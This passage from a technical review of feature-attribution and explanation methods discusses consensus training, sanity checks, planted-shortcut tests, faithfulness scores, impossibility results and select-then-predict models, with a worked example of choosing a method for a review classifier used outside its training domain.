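Another response is to change the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets with a penalty for disagreement between plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. On California house prices, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not included in the penalty, such as SmoothGrad and LIME (from 56% to 79%). The networks lost some accuracy (less than two percentage points on electricity prices) but remained more accurate than linear models.

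The training seems to work partly by making the networks more linear. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the choice of neighbourhood matters much less. Linearity isn't the whole explanation, though, because stronger weight decay also made the networks more linear but hardly improved agreement.

Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data to check whether the explanations had become uninformative. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one random feature in its top five for 11.8% of examples with ordinary training and for 9.1% with the penalty. Random rankings would have done so for over 98%. This is good evidence that the explanations still separate useful features from useless ones, but it doesn't show that they rank the useful ones correctly.

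Consensus training also doesn't settle a disagreement about a model already in use, because it replaces that model with another. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured agreement on held-out rows of the same datasets, so it is unclear whether the agreement would hold on out-of-domain data. A network that is nearly linear around its training data may be much less linear elsewhere.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

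Methods can agree because they share a flaw. Suppose a classifier recognises black cats by their dark fur, and we explain it with input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, using a black reference image. Both methods multiply by the difference between a pixel and black, which is zero for a black pixel. Both therefore assign the fur no importance, although the classifier relies on it.

Disagreement between methods can be more informative than agreement. Suppose each review has exactly one word whose removal would lower the score most, and two methods are both meant to find it. If they pick different words in 60% of reviews, at least one of them is wrong in each of those reviews, so their average error rate is at least 30%. If they always pick the same word, their error rate could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

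Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work in different ways. SmoothGrad is an average of gradients, so its agreement with plain gradients adds little. Agreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients would add more, because LIME uses texts with missing words and Integrated Gradients uses gradients. Even then, someone should check whether the words they agree on affect the prediction more than random words do.

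### Whether disagreement grows out-of-domain

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that measures whether methods disagree more about the same inputs when the model is outside its training domain, so this meaning of "different results" appears to be untested. Firmawan and Darnoto's comparison of SHAP and attention doesn't settle the question, because both the task and the texts changed. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, found that explanations of images and scientific tables can become unreliable when the data shifts, even if the prediction is right. That result concerns the quality of explanations, not how much methods differ.

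Explanation methods could disagree either more or less on out-of-domain data than on in-domain data. Krishna and colleagues found signs that disagreement increases with model complexity, and a model may behave more erratically on unfamiliar text. But plain gradients and Integrated Gradients often differ because the model's output has levelled off near a very confident prediction, so these two methods might agree more if the model is less confident out-of-domain.

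The 2022 review experiment already used the right design. For each Yelp review, researchers could measure how much two methods agree when explaining the Yelp-trained model and when explaining a film-trained model. Using the same reviews would keep text length and the agreement expected by chance fixed. Researchers would need to train several models per domain with different random seeds, to separate the effect of the training domain from ordinary variation between models.

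## Checking an explanation when the right answer is unknown

Suppose a film-review classifier labels a restaurant review negative, and an attribution method highlights "waiter". To check the highlight, we would need to know which words the classifier relied on. Words marked by people don't tell us this, because they show which words people would use. We can inspect the classifier's full computation, but it is a very long list of multiplications and additions. The explanation is meant to summarise that list, and we have no correct summary to compare it with.

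Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They damage the model and check whether the explanation changes, or they build a case in which they know what the model relies on. They have run these tests mostly on in-domain data, so for each test it matters whether passing is also evidence that the explanation can be trusted on new data.

### Randomising the model's weights

Destroying what a network has learned should change the explanations of its predictions. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested image attributions this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new saliency map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the real labels.

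Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the model's layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation failed even when every layer was randomized, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

Integrated Gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signed ranking of the pixels no longer correlated with the original. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible whatever the network does. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop in rank correlation for Integrated Gradients once the last layer is randomized, and warns that results depend on how the new weights are drawn.

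Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method can pass with useless explanations. For example, a method could assign random importance values using a seed computed from the model's weights. It would pass because any change to the weights would completely change its explanations.

Failing a sanity check is more informative than passing one, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that a failure can come from the task rather than the method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and their similar maps could both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one, they placed two photographs side by side and let only one determine the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain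 gradients then highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

Their evidence is mainly example maps, and it doesn't fully rule out a problem with Guided Backpropagation, because Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that the method partly reconstructs its input image. But the evidence does show that the test's outcome depends on the data, so passing on film reviews doesn't establish that a method would pass on restaurant reviews. The test requires no labels, so anyone with the film classifier can repeat it on restaurant reviews.

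A variant of the test could also help explain why, in the cross-domain review experiment, Integrated Gradients ranked words similarly for models trained on different domains. Researchers could reset a classifier's weights to those of the original pretrained BERT, rather than to random values, and explain the same reviews again. If the ranking hardly changed, the agreement between domains would mostly reflect what the models had in common before training on reviews.

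### Synthetic data with known relevant features

Researchers can also generate data from a rule they choose, so that they know which features matter. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five post-hoc methods on such data from XAI-Bench, a benchmark with ground-truth explanations. They report that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. MAPLE did better than Shapley-based methods when correlation was high, and LIME got worse as the number of features grew.

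If that holds more widely, the method that ranks first in one domain may not rank first in another, because correlations between features often differ between domains. Synthetic data make this easy to study, since a researcher can train a model on data where two features are correlated and test it on data where they are not.

The weakness is that the model may not use the rule behind the data. If bonus is a fixed share of salary, as in the earlier loan example, a network could learn to predict from bonus even though the rule uses salary. An explanation that correctly reported this would count as wrong. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that only perfect knowledge of the model gives ground truth. Researchers can get it by writing the model themselves, but a model simple enough to write by hand has little in common with BERT.

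### Planting a shortcut in the training data

A compromise is to train a real network on real data and plant one feature that it will almost certainly rely on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this for text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They inserted invented tokens, which appeared nowhere in the original data, into copies of real reviews and labeled each copy according to its tokens. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". In a harder version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label. Adding these copies made the training data 20% larger.

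They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test reviews that all contained it, the BERT models trained with the shortcut averaged 99.9% accuracy, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the chance level. Nothing else in those reviews could predict the label, so the planted tokens must have been the most important ones. Accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changed.

When the right answer is known, scoring is simple. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that a method puts at the top of its ranking, and mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go to find them all. If a method ranks the two planted tokens first and fourth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 4.

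Bastings and colleagues found that some popular versions of the methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts. Performance could depend significantly on details such as the reference input, or whether the method explained a probability or a raw score. A planted token is easy to find, though, because it decides the prediction by itself. A method that finds it may still fail when a prediction depends a little on each of twenty ordinary words.

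### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

Unlike Bastings and colleagues, a user who inherits a classifier usually doesn't know which tokens to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty.

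To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the shortcuts.

They then explained images containing the tag, and compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The comparison uses the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical:

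| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. But on the dog photographs, they highlighted it about as strongly when the network ignored it, and plain gradients highlighted it slightly more strongly. A user who saw a highlighted tag could not have told whether the network relied on it. Every method performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

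When the images contained no tag, Guided Backpropagation's maps for the faulty and normal hand networks had a similarity of 0.75, so a user would not have noticed the fault from them. For the other three methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods don't reveal an unknown shortcut either, but their maps did differ between the two networks. It is hard to tell whether the shortcut caused this difference without knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ.

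They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among participants who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad. The normal model got a median of 4 from this group with SmoothGrad, so SmoothGrad may have helped a little, but not enough to make people reject the faulty model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned about shortcuts and used TCAV, which tests whether a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

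*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score how well any type of explainer can detect unknown shortcuts, and argues, more hopefully, that some methods may be effective. Most users have only one model, however, so they also need to recognise a suspicious explanation without a normal model to compare it with.

Unknown shortcuts are a particular problem when the domain changes. If the tag appears only on X-rays from the old hospital, explanations of X-rays from the new one can't highlight it. These explanations may look reasonable even when the missing tag causes the network to make mistakes. Someone looking for shortcuts should therefore explain predictions on the old data as well as the new.

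### Planting a known feature in out-of-domain data

Bastings and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues took their test examples from the same sources as their training examples. The text protocol can be adapted to a new domain. For a film classifier and restaurant reviews, it would work like this:

1. Choose a pair of invented tokens whose order will determine the label, and add film reviews containing them to the training data. Train one classifier on this mixture and another on the original film reviews.
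2. Insert the same tokens into restaurant reviews at random positions. Toss a coin for each review to decide the order, and so the label.
3. Check the shortcut on these restaurant reviews. The classifier trained on the mixture should follow it almost every time, and the other should be right about half the time.
4. Explain the first classifier's predictions on film and restaurant reviews that contain the tokens, and calculate each method's precision and mean rank in both domains.
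5. Train a third classifier on film reviews in which the tokens appear but have nothing to do with the label. If a method highlights the tokens for this classifier too, it is reacting to their oddity.

None of this requires labeling the restaurant reviews, because the coin toss supplies the labels. The third step is essential because a shortcut learned from film reviews might not work as well in other text. If the classifier still followed the shortcut but a method's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.70, the method would have become worse at finding the same known feature. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can't provide such direct evidence.

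The reviews should be similar in length, or the scores should be compared with chance. If k of a text's n tokens are planted, random importance values have an average precision of k/n and an average rank of k(n + 1)/(k + 1). With two planted tokens, the average precision is 0.11 and the average rank is 13 for a text of 19 tokens, compared with 0.008 and 162 for a text of 242 tokens.

Even this test covers only one kind of feature, in a classifier retrained for the test. It can show that LIME finds planted tokens in restaurant reviews, but not that LIME was right to highlight "waiter" in a particular review.

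### Evaluating the scores themselves

Faithfulness scores have the same problem as explanations, because nobody knows the correct score. Hedström and colleagues used two faithfulness scores to rank three attribution methods on a network that recognises digits pasted onto photographs. Plain gradients came first on one score and last on the other. The team argues that without ground truth, no one can establish a score's validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). But researchers can still study its reliability (whether it behaves consistently).

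MetaQuantus is a framework for testing the scores used to rate explanations. A score should change little when a small change to the input or the model's weights leaves the predicted class the same, but a lot when the change is drastic, such as randomising the weights.

These requirements can expose a bad score, but a score could meet both and still be useless as a measure of faithfulness. For example, the model's confidence in its prediction is fairly stable under tiny changes and usually changes a lot when the weights are randomized, but it doesn't depend on the explanation.

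A score that is reliable on film reviews may not be reliable on restaurant reviews, where predictions can be more fragile. MetaQuantus tests a score's reliability without needing known correct explanations, so a team can repeat the test on the new data before using the score there.

### Two tests of the same explanations

If two tests of faithfulness work, they should broadly agree about which methods are best. Chrysostomou and Aletras checked this with FRESH, a select-then-predict approach that trains a new classifier on rationales alone. They expected the new classifier to predict accurately from the rationales of methods with high sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For each of eighteen combinations of training and test data, they correlated each score with the new classifier's F1 across the five attribution methods.

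Only 4 of the 36 correlations were statistically significant, 3 of them out-of-domain. The paper concludes that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can't serve as early indicators of how well such a classifier will do.

This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds. Each correlation is based on only five methods, so it had to reach about 0.9 to be significant, and two correlations of 0.87 did not. Of the 36 correlations, 33 were positive, with averages of about 0.41 for sufficiency and 0.36 for comprehensiveness. The tests seem to agree somewhat, but far too little for one to replace the other. The data may also contain errors, because Integrated Gradients has the same F1 as another method in five of the nine Amazon combinations.

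The tests conflicted most clearly out-of-domain. For the Yelp-trained model on SST, scaled attention had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the five methods, but its rationales gave the lowest F1, 59.3 compared with 69.8 for plain attention. The correlations of sufficiency and comprehensiveness with F1 were both −0.67, but in-domain on Yelp they were 0.82 and 0.55, so two tests that agree in one domain may not agree in another.

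Some conflict between FRESH and the erasure scores is expected, because a new classifier can learn from words that the original one ignored, as in the test on later Yelp reviews. FRESH also used one rationale length, while the erasure scores are averages over four.

### The same output by a different route

An explanation can also score well because the altered input produces the right output in the wrong way. Zhang and McMillan (2025) show this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* for insertion, the image score that resembles sufficiency. Their method searches directly for the pixel ranking with the highest insertion score. It scored 0.849 on ImageNet with ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM scored 0.563.

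To see how the network produced these predictions, they looked at the channels in a late layer, each of which responds to some visual pattern. For every intact image, they switched off whichever channel lowered the prediction's probability most, then the next, until the probability had fallen below half its original value. They then calculated the insertion score again with those channels off:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the supporting channels off}}{\text{insertion score with all channels on}}$$

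If an explanation works through the same channels as the original prediction, ρ should be low. It was between 0.36 and 0.46 for the established methods tabulated, but 0.79 and 0.82 for the optimised rankings on two networks. Those rankings mostly worked through channels that the original prediction hadn't depended on. Switching off the same number of random channels changed almost nothing. Starting from a black image, the optimisation made ResNet-50 predict the requested class for 97% of targets.

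Established methods don't search for high scores in this way, so the finding is mainly a warning about methods that do. In this case, checking a second ordinary score would also have raised suspicion, because the optimised rankings did badly on deletion. Zhang and McMillan use ρ to compare methods and don't set a threshold for calling an explanation faithful. Their version of ρ for a vision transformer masks image patches instead of channels, and it didn't separate the optimised rankings from two other methods.

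The test uses the network's own prediction as its target, so it can run on unlabelled images from a new domain. It should be repeated there, since the network may use different channels to classify unfamiliar images.

### What attributions can't guarantee

Users often want to learn from an attribution what would happen if something changed. For example, an applicant with a positive attribution for income may conclude that a higher income would raise their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that some of the most popular methods can't guarantee that such conclusions are correct.

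The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The method is complete, which means that its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output on a baseline. It is also linear, which means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.
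- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any way the user wants to test within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Suppose the user has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both taken for the worst possible model. The theorem states that

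$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on these attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

For example, the models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both go from 0 at a baseline of x = 0 to 1 at an input of x = 1, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But if x increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88. The attribution correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but the user asked what happens when x increases.

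The theorem concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so explanations might be more reliable for a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether explanations could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

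Users can still answer some questions. All of these methods recover the correct behaviour of a linear model, and for any smooth model the gradient reliably gives the effect of a small enough change. For larger changes, the user can run the model on changed inputs. In a model whose output never changes faster than its input, if changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by 1%, five random trials will detect this effect with a probability of at least 92%. The number of trials needed rises steeply with the number of features that may change together, and ten features require about 20,000 trials.

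The theorem requires features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or absent. Running the film classifier on the restaurant review without "waiter" is still the most direct way to check that highlight. This tests the deployed classifier on the new domain, so it needs no labels and doesn't depend on results from film reviews. Like any erasure test, it can miss words that matter only in combination.

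## Choosing a method for a model used outside its training domain

Suppose a shop has a sentiment classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and wants to use it on reviews of pantry goods. Staff will see a few highlighted words with each prediction, so the shop needs a method for choosing those words. The 2022 cross-domain experiment included this transfer, and the shop could use its published scores to choose a method.

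The following procedure combines tests that researchers have mostly studied separately:

1. State the decision that the explanation must support.
2. Fix the output to explain, the reference input and the unit of explanation.
3. List the methods that the available access allows, with their cost.
4. Draw a sample from the new domain.
5. Score each method and several random baselines on the sample, with intervals.
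6. Drop the methods that are not clearly above random.
7. Repeat the scoring with a second way of removing words.
8. Run a planted-feature check on the methods that remain.
9. Choose a method, or none, and set a date or trigger for repeating the test.

### Settling the question and listing the methods

The first step is to identify the decision the explanation will inform, because that determines what the explanation has to get right. Staff deciding whether to double-check a "negative" label need to see a few words the classifier relied on. A manager who wants to know whether better packaging would raise ratings needs evidence about customers, which an account of the classifier can't provide. Sarpong and Commey call confusing these two kinds of evidence a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. The step has failed if nobody can name an action that a different explanation would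 change.

A method can also be right about how much a feature matters but wrong about its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder with the effects of changing those features inside a model. In the linear setting, SHAP's scores correlated with the observed effects at 0.26 for importance and −0.05 for direction. The weights of a simple linear probe reached 0.41 for direction. The shop should therefore test the signs separately if it wants to colour words by whether they count for or against a prediction.

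Fixing the output, reference and unit ensures that all the methods explain the same thing. The shop might choose the probability of the predicted class as the output and whole words as the unit. Sarpong and Commey list common references, such as zeros, the average input, an example from the training data, or a paraphrase of the sentence. A reference from the training data would be text about guitars, so "biscuits" in a pantry review might get credit just for being unusual. If switching between two reasonable references changes the top words, the shop needs a reason to prefer one of them.

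The next step is to see which methods the shop can run:

| Access to the model | Method | Typical computation for each review |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | LIME, Kernel SHAP | Hundreds or thousands of runs |
| Attention weights | Attention | One run |
| Attention weights and gradients | Scaled attention | One forward and one backward pass |
| Gradients | Input times gradient | One forward and one backward pass |
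| Gradients | Integrated Gradients | One forward and one backward pass for each point on the path, often about 50 |
| Gradients and activations | DeepLift | One forward and one backward pass, plus a run on the reference |

Listing access and running time early saves the shop from testing a method it can't deploy. The list is wrong if the chosen method proves too slow for users or needs access the model's provider doesn't offer. If the provider returns only a label, the shop can't calculate sufficiency or comprehensiveness, but it can count how often removing the highlighted words changes the label.

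The tests need computation too. With four rationale lengths and two scores, each method takes eight runs per review, so five methods on 2,000 reviews take 80,000 runs. Twenty random rankings per review take another 320,000 runs, but these can be reused for every method.

### Sampling and scoring

The sample should come from the reviews that the classifier will receive, including very short and untidy ones, because the ranking of methods can depend on the text. In the pantry test set, only about 5% of reviews are negative, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 25 negative reviews. If staff mostly read explanations of negative predictions, the shop should sample more of those and report their scores separately. The sample is unsuitable if its review lengths or predicted classes differ from those in daily use, unless the shop corrects for the difference.

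For each review, the shop should subtract the average score of several random rankings from the method's score, because a single random ranking may score high or low by chance. An interval around the average difference shows how much the result depends on the reviews in the sample. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 across reviews, the 95% interval is about ±0.03 with 400 reviews and ±0.01 with 3,500. With 400 reviews, a lead of 0.24 would be obvious, but a lead of 0.02 could easily be noise.

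These intervals describe one trained classifier. They are enough for anyone who will keep using that classifier, but anyone who plans to retrain it should also measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

The more methods the shop tests, the more likely it is that a useless one will pass by chance. If five useless methods each have a 2.5% chance of passing on each of two independent scores, the chance of at least one false pass across the ten tests is 22%. The shop can reduce this risk by requiring a method to pass on both scores and then checking the best one on fresh reviews. If its lead disappears on those reviews, the first result was probably luck.

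A method should also beat random by enough to be useful. With thousands of reviews, the interval for a lead of 0.01 may exclude zero even though the highlights would barely help staff. The shop should set a minimum lead before looking at the scores.

### The instruments classifier on pantry reviews

Chrysostomou and Aletras published these average scores for the classifier trained on instrument reviews:

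| Method | Comprehensiveness, instruments | Comprehensiveness, pantry | Sufficiency, instruments | Sufficiency, pantry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Scaled attention | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| DeepLift | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Input times gradient | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

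A shop that could not use attention weights would have picked DeepLift from the in-domain scores. It had the best sufficiency of the remaining methods and tied for the best comprehensiveness, where it beat random word selection by 0.03. But on pantry reviews, removing the words DeepLift selected lowered the classifier's confidence slightly less than removing random words did.

DeepLift's sufficiency of 0.23 on pantry reviews is just above the random score of 0.22, so DeepLift would narrowly pass a test that used only sufficiency and ignored uncertainty. But its other score is slightly below random, so the shop has no good reason to keep it. Scaled attention is well above random on both.

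The averages hide a larger problem, because they include rationales that contain half the review. These are the pantry comprehensiveness scores for shorter rationales:

| Share of tokens | Random | Scaled attention | DeepLift | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

An average pantry review has 24 tokens, so these lengths are roughly one, two and five tokens. DeepLift scores below random at all three, on sufficiency as well. Its average is close to random, so it must have beaten random at the 50% length, but few people would find half a review useful as a highlight.

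DeepLift was already a poor choice for highlighting one or two words before the shop changed domain, and the shop could have noticed this. On instrument reviews, DeepLift's comprehensiveness was 0.08 at the 2% length, compared with 0.16 for random, and 0.22 at the 10% length, compared with 0.23. The change of domain turned its small average lead over random into a small deficit. The shop should score explanations at the length its staff will see.

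Integrated Gradients has a small lead on comprehensiveness at every length in the table, but its sufficiency is the same as random to two decimals (0.20, 0.21 and 0.23). The words it selects, on their own, therefore preserve the prediction no better than random words do. Scaled attention is the only method left unless the shop accepts Integrated Gradients for a very small benefit on one score.

Even scaled attention only partly explains a prediction. When it selects 20% of the tokens, removing them eliminates about two thirds of the confidence that the full review adds over an empty input, while keeping only those tokens preserves about half of that added confidence. The shop could fairly label them "words that strongly affected this prediction", but not "the reason for this prediction".

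### Checking and deciding

So far the shop has evidence from only one way of removing words, which may happen to favour scaled attention. If scaled attention loses its lead when words are removed another way, the shop shouldn't average the two results and carry on, because it doesn't know which one to believe.

The planted-feature check matters because both ways of removing words could give a high score to the same bad explanation. The check is valid only if the retrained copy of the classifier relies on the planted tokens in pantry reviews. If it does and scaled attention misses those tokens, scaled attention has failed.

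If several methods pass every test but highlight different words, the shop can check the possible causes of disagreement and return to the decision it stated at the start. If only one passes, the shop should record the classifier's version, the reference, the rationale length and the scores so that someone can repeat the test.

The shop should repeat the test whenever it retrains the classifier, and when the attributions or the mix of predicted classes change noticeably. It should also run the test on fixed dates, because these signals can miss a problem. Accuracy alone is a poor trigger, as the later FactCheck claims showed. If a scheduled test finds a large drop that no trigger caught, the shop should test more often.

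### Models that select before they predict

If no post-hoc method passes, the shop could replace the classifier with a select-then-predict model. Its final prediction depends only on the words it selects, so the shop knows which words that step used.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two such models. HardKuma trains a selector and a classifier together. The selector gives each word a gate that can be closed, open or partly open, and these gates control how much of each word reaches the classifier. FRESH trains a new BERT model on the words that an attribution method ranked highest for the original model.

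HardKuma's F1 did not differ significantly from that of a model trained on full texts in 9 of 12 out-of-domain pairs. FRESH achieved this in 5, using scaled attention. But these counts don't make HardKuma the better model, because Chrysostomou and Aletras compared it with a bi-LSTM, an older and usually weaker type of network, and compared FRESH with BERT. For instruments to pantry, the results were:

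| Model | F1 on pantry reviews |
|---|---|
| BERT, full text | 68.2 |
| FRESH with scaled attention | 64.5 |
| FRESH with DeepLift | 63.1 |
| Bi-LSTM, full text | 61.1 |
| HardKuma | 59.5 |

FRESH is five points more accurate than HardKuma, even though HardKuma is among the nine successes here and FRESH is among the failures. In the paper's detailed results, FRESH with scaled attention or DeepLift beat HardKuma in all but two cases, although the paper reports that it did so in every case. HardKuma scored 66.8 against FRESH's 66.1 on digital music in-domain, and 72.4 against the better of FRESH's two scores, 67.2, on Yelp to SST.

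A large loss can also be statistically non-significant. From SST to IMDB, HardKuma scored 65.7 and the bi-LSTM 71.9, but HardKuma's standard deviation over five runs was 15.1, so the test could hardly detect a six-point gap. From IMDB to Yelp, HardKuma scored 47.2 and the bi-LSTM 41.0, so HardKuma matched a model that had itself failed. Of HardKuma's other seven successes, those in the Amazon group are more convincing, because all six transfers passed and HardKuma never trailed by more than 1.6 points.

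 The seventh, from SST to Yelp, again had a very large standard deviation (11.6).

The FRESH results for Integrated Gradients need particular caution. In the five Amazon tests where its mean F1 matches another method's, the standard deviation and calibration error match too, and copying errors seem the most likely explanation. On digital music reviews, for example, the instruments model has an F1 of 60.0 with both Integrated Gradients and scaled attention, although the two methods' scores are 21 points apart on instrument reviews.

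The problem is worse in the results for contiguous rationales, which keep one unbroken span of text instead of scattered words. All 18 of these results for Integrated Gradients match another method's. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that contiguous spans raised Integrated Gradients' F1 on IMDB from 59.7 to 82.5, but DeepLift has the same score and deviation, so the reported gain is unreliable. Input times gradient has distinct figures, and its F1 rose with contiguous spans in 17 of the 18 tests, though often by only a few points.

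### Select-then-predict models on later data

Zhao and colleagues tested HardKuma and FRESH on later data, along with SPECTRA, which always selects the same words from the same text, whereas HardKuma's selection involves random sampling. The table gives the F1 points that each model lost compared with its full-text counterpart, first in the training period and then in the latest test set. A negative number means that selecting words helped:

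| Dataset | FRESH with scaled attention | HardKuma | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2.1 → 2.2 | 2.5 → 2.0 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| X-FACT | 5.7 → 8.2 | 24.4 → 17.5 | 12.3 → 9.4 |
| FactCheck | −0.7 → −0.7 | 8.3 → 7.9 | 5.1 → 6.6 |
| Digital music | 5.7 → 8.0 | 0.6 → 2.3 | 23.4 → 15.4 |
| Pantry | 7.4 → 10.3 | 3.9 → 4.3 | 18.5 → 15.5 |
| Yelp | 3.8 → 2.5 | 19.7 → 23.2 | 6.3 → 8.5 |

Zhao and colleagues advise using HardKuma and SPECTRA on later data only if they match the full-text model in the training period. The table supports this, since the large losses were already present in that period. HardKuma's training-period F1 on X-FACT was only 9.9 in all five runs, which suggests it put every claim in the same class. On FactCheck it selected 79% of the text, so its rationales would not have saved a reader much time.

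FRESH was more reliable, but its loss grew by two or three points on X-FACT and both kinds of Amazon review. A shop considering it should measure the loss on recent reviews from the new domain rather than rely on the original test.

### The selection step stays unexplained

A select-then-predict model shows which words reached the final classifier, but not why the selector chose them. The selector processes the whole review, so its choice of words can signal the sentiment to the classifier. Suppose it selects "the" from every positive review and "and" from every negative one. The final classifier could then predict perfectly from words that have nothing to do with sentiment. These words would faithfully explain the final classifier's prediction, but not how the whole system determined the review's sentiment.

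Joint training, as in HardKuma, could reward this kind of signalling. FRESH gives the selector no such reward, but its selection still depends on a BERT model that was given the full text. Zhao and colleagues found that FRESH with scaled attention reproduced almost all of BERT's predictions on FactCheck in every period. On the later claims, removing the selected words affected BERT about as little as removing random words. The claims may have contained redundant evidence, or the selection may have revealed BERT's prediction. The published results can't distinguish between the two.

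The selector's training domain can also affect how much text it selects. HardKuma selected 57% of an average SST sentence when trained on SST, but 14% when trained on Yelp. The Yelp-trained model kept about 11 tokens from both Yelp and IMDB reviews, although IMDB reviews are much longer. A useful test is to change words the selector left out and see whether its selection changes. If it does, the unselected words also influenced the prediction.

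### Language models built to be interpretable

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs proposed building explanations into a language model from the start of training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the company's model, Steerling-8B, and define faithfulness by two conditions:

- Agreement: the attribution scores predict the effect of a specified change to the model or its input, within a stated tolerance.
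- Validity: training has prepared the model for inputs or internal states changed in that way.

Suppose an attribution gives "stale" 1.2 points of a model's raw score for "negative", and the tolerance is 0.3. The attribution meets the agreement condition for masking "stale" if doing so lowers the score by 1.0, but not if it lowers the score by only 0.2. Validity also requires that the model was trained on texts with masked words.

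Steerling-8B learns to fill in masked tokens, so a mask is a familiar sign that a word is missing. It also has a layer that represents each internal state h as a sum:

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Here k̂ combines concepts with human-readable labels, û combines concepts the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. The last step from this layer to the raw score of each possible token is linear, so each concept's contribution to that score can be calculated exactly.

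This exactness covers only the last step. A network with billions of parameters determines which concepts are active, and the sum doesn't explain how it does so. The objection to select-then-predict models therefore also applies here. Madsen and colleagues explicitly limit their guarantee to particular attributions and don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They also warn that a concept labelled "sports" could carry hidden information about gender, which would make the label misleading even though the concept's contribution is exact.

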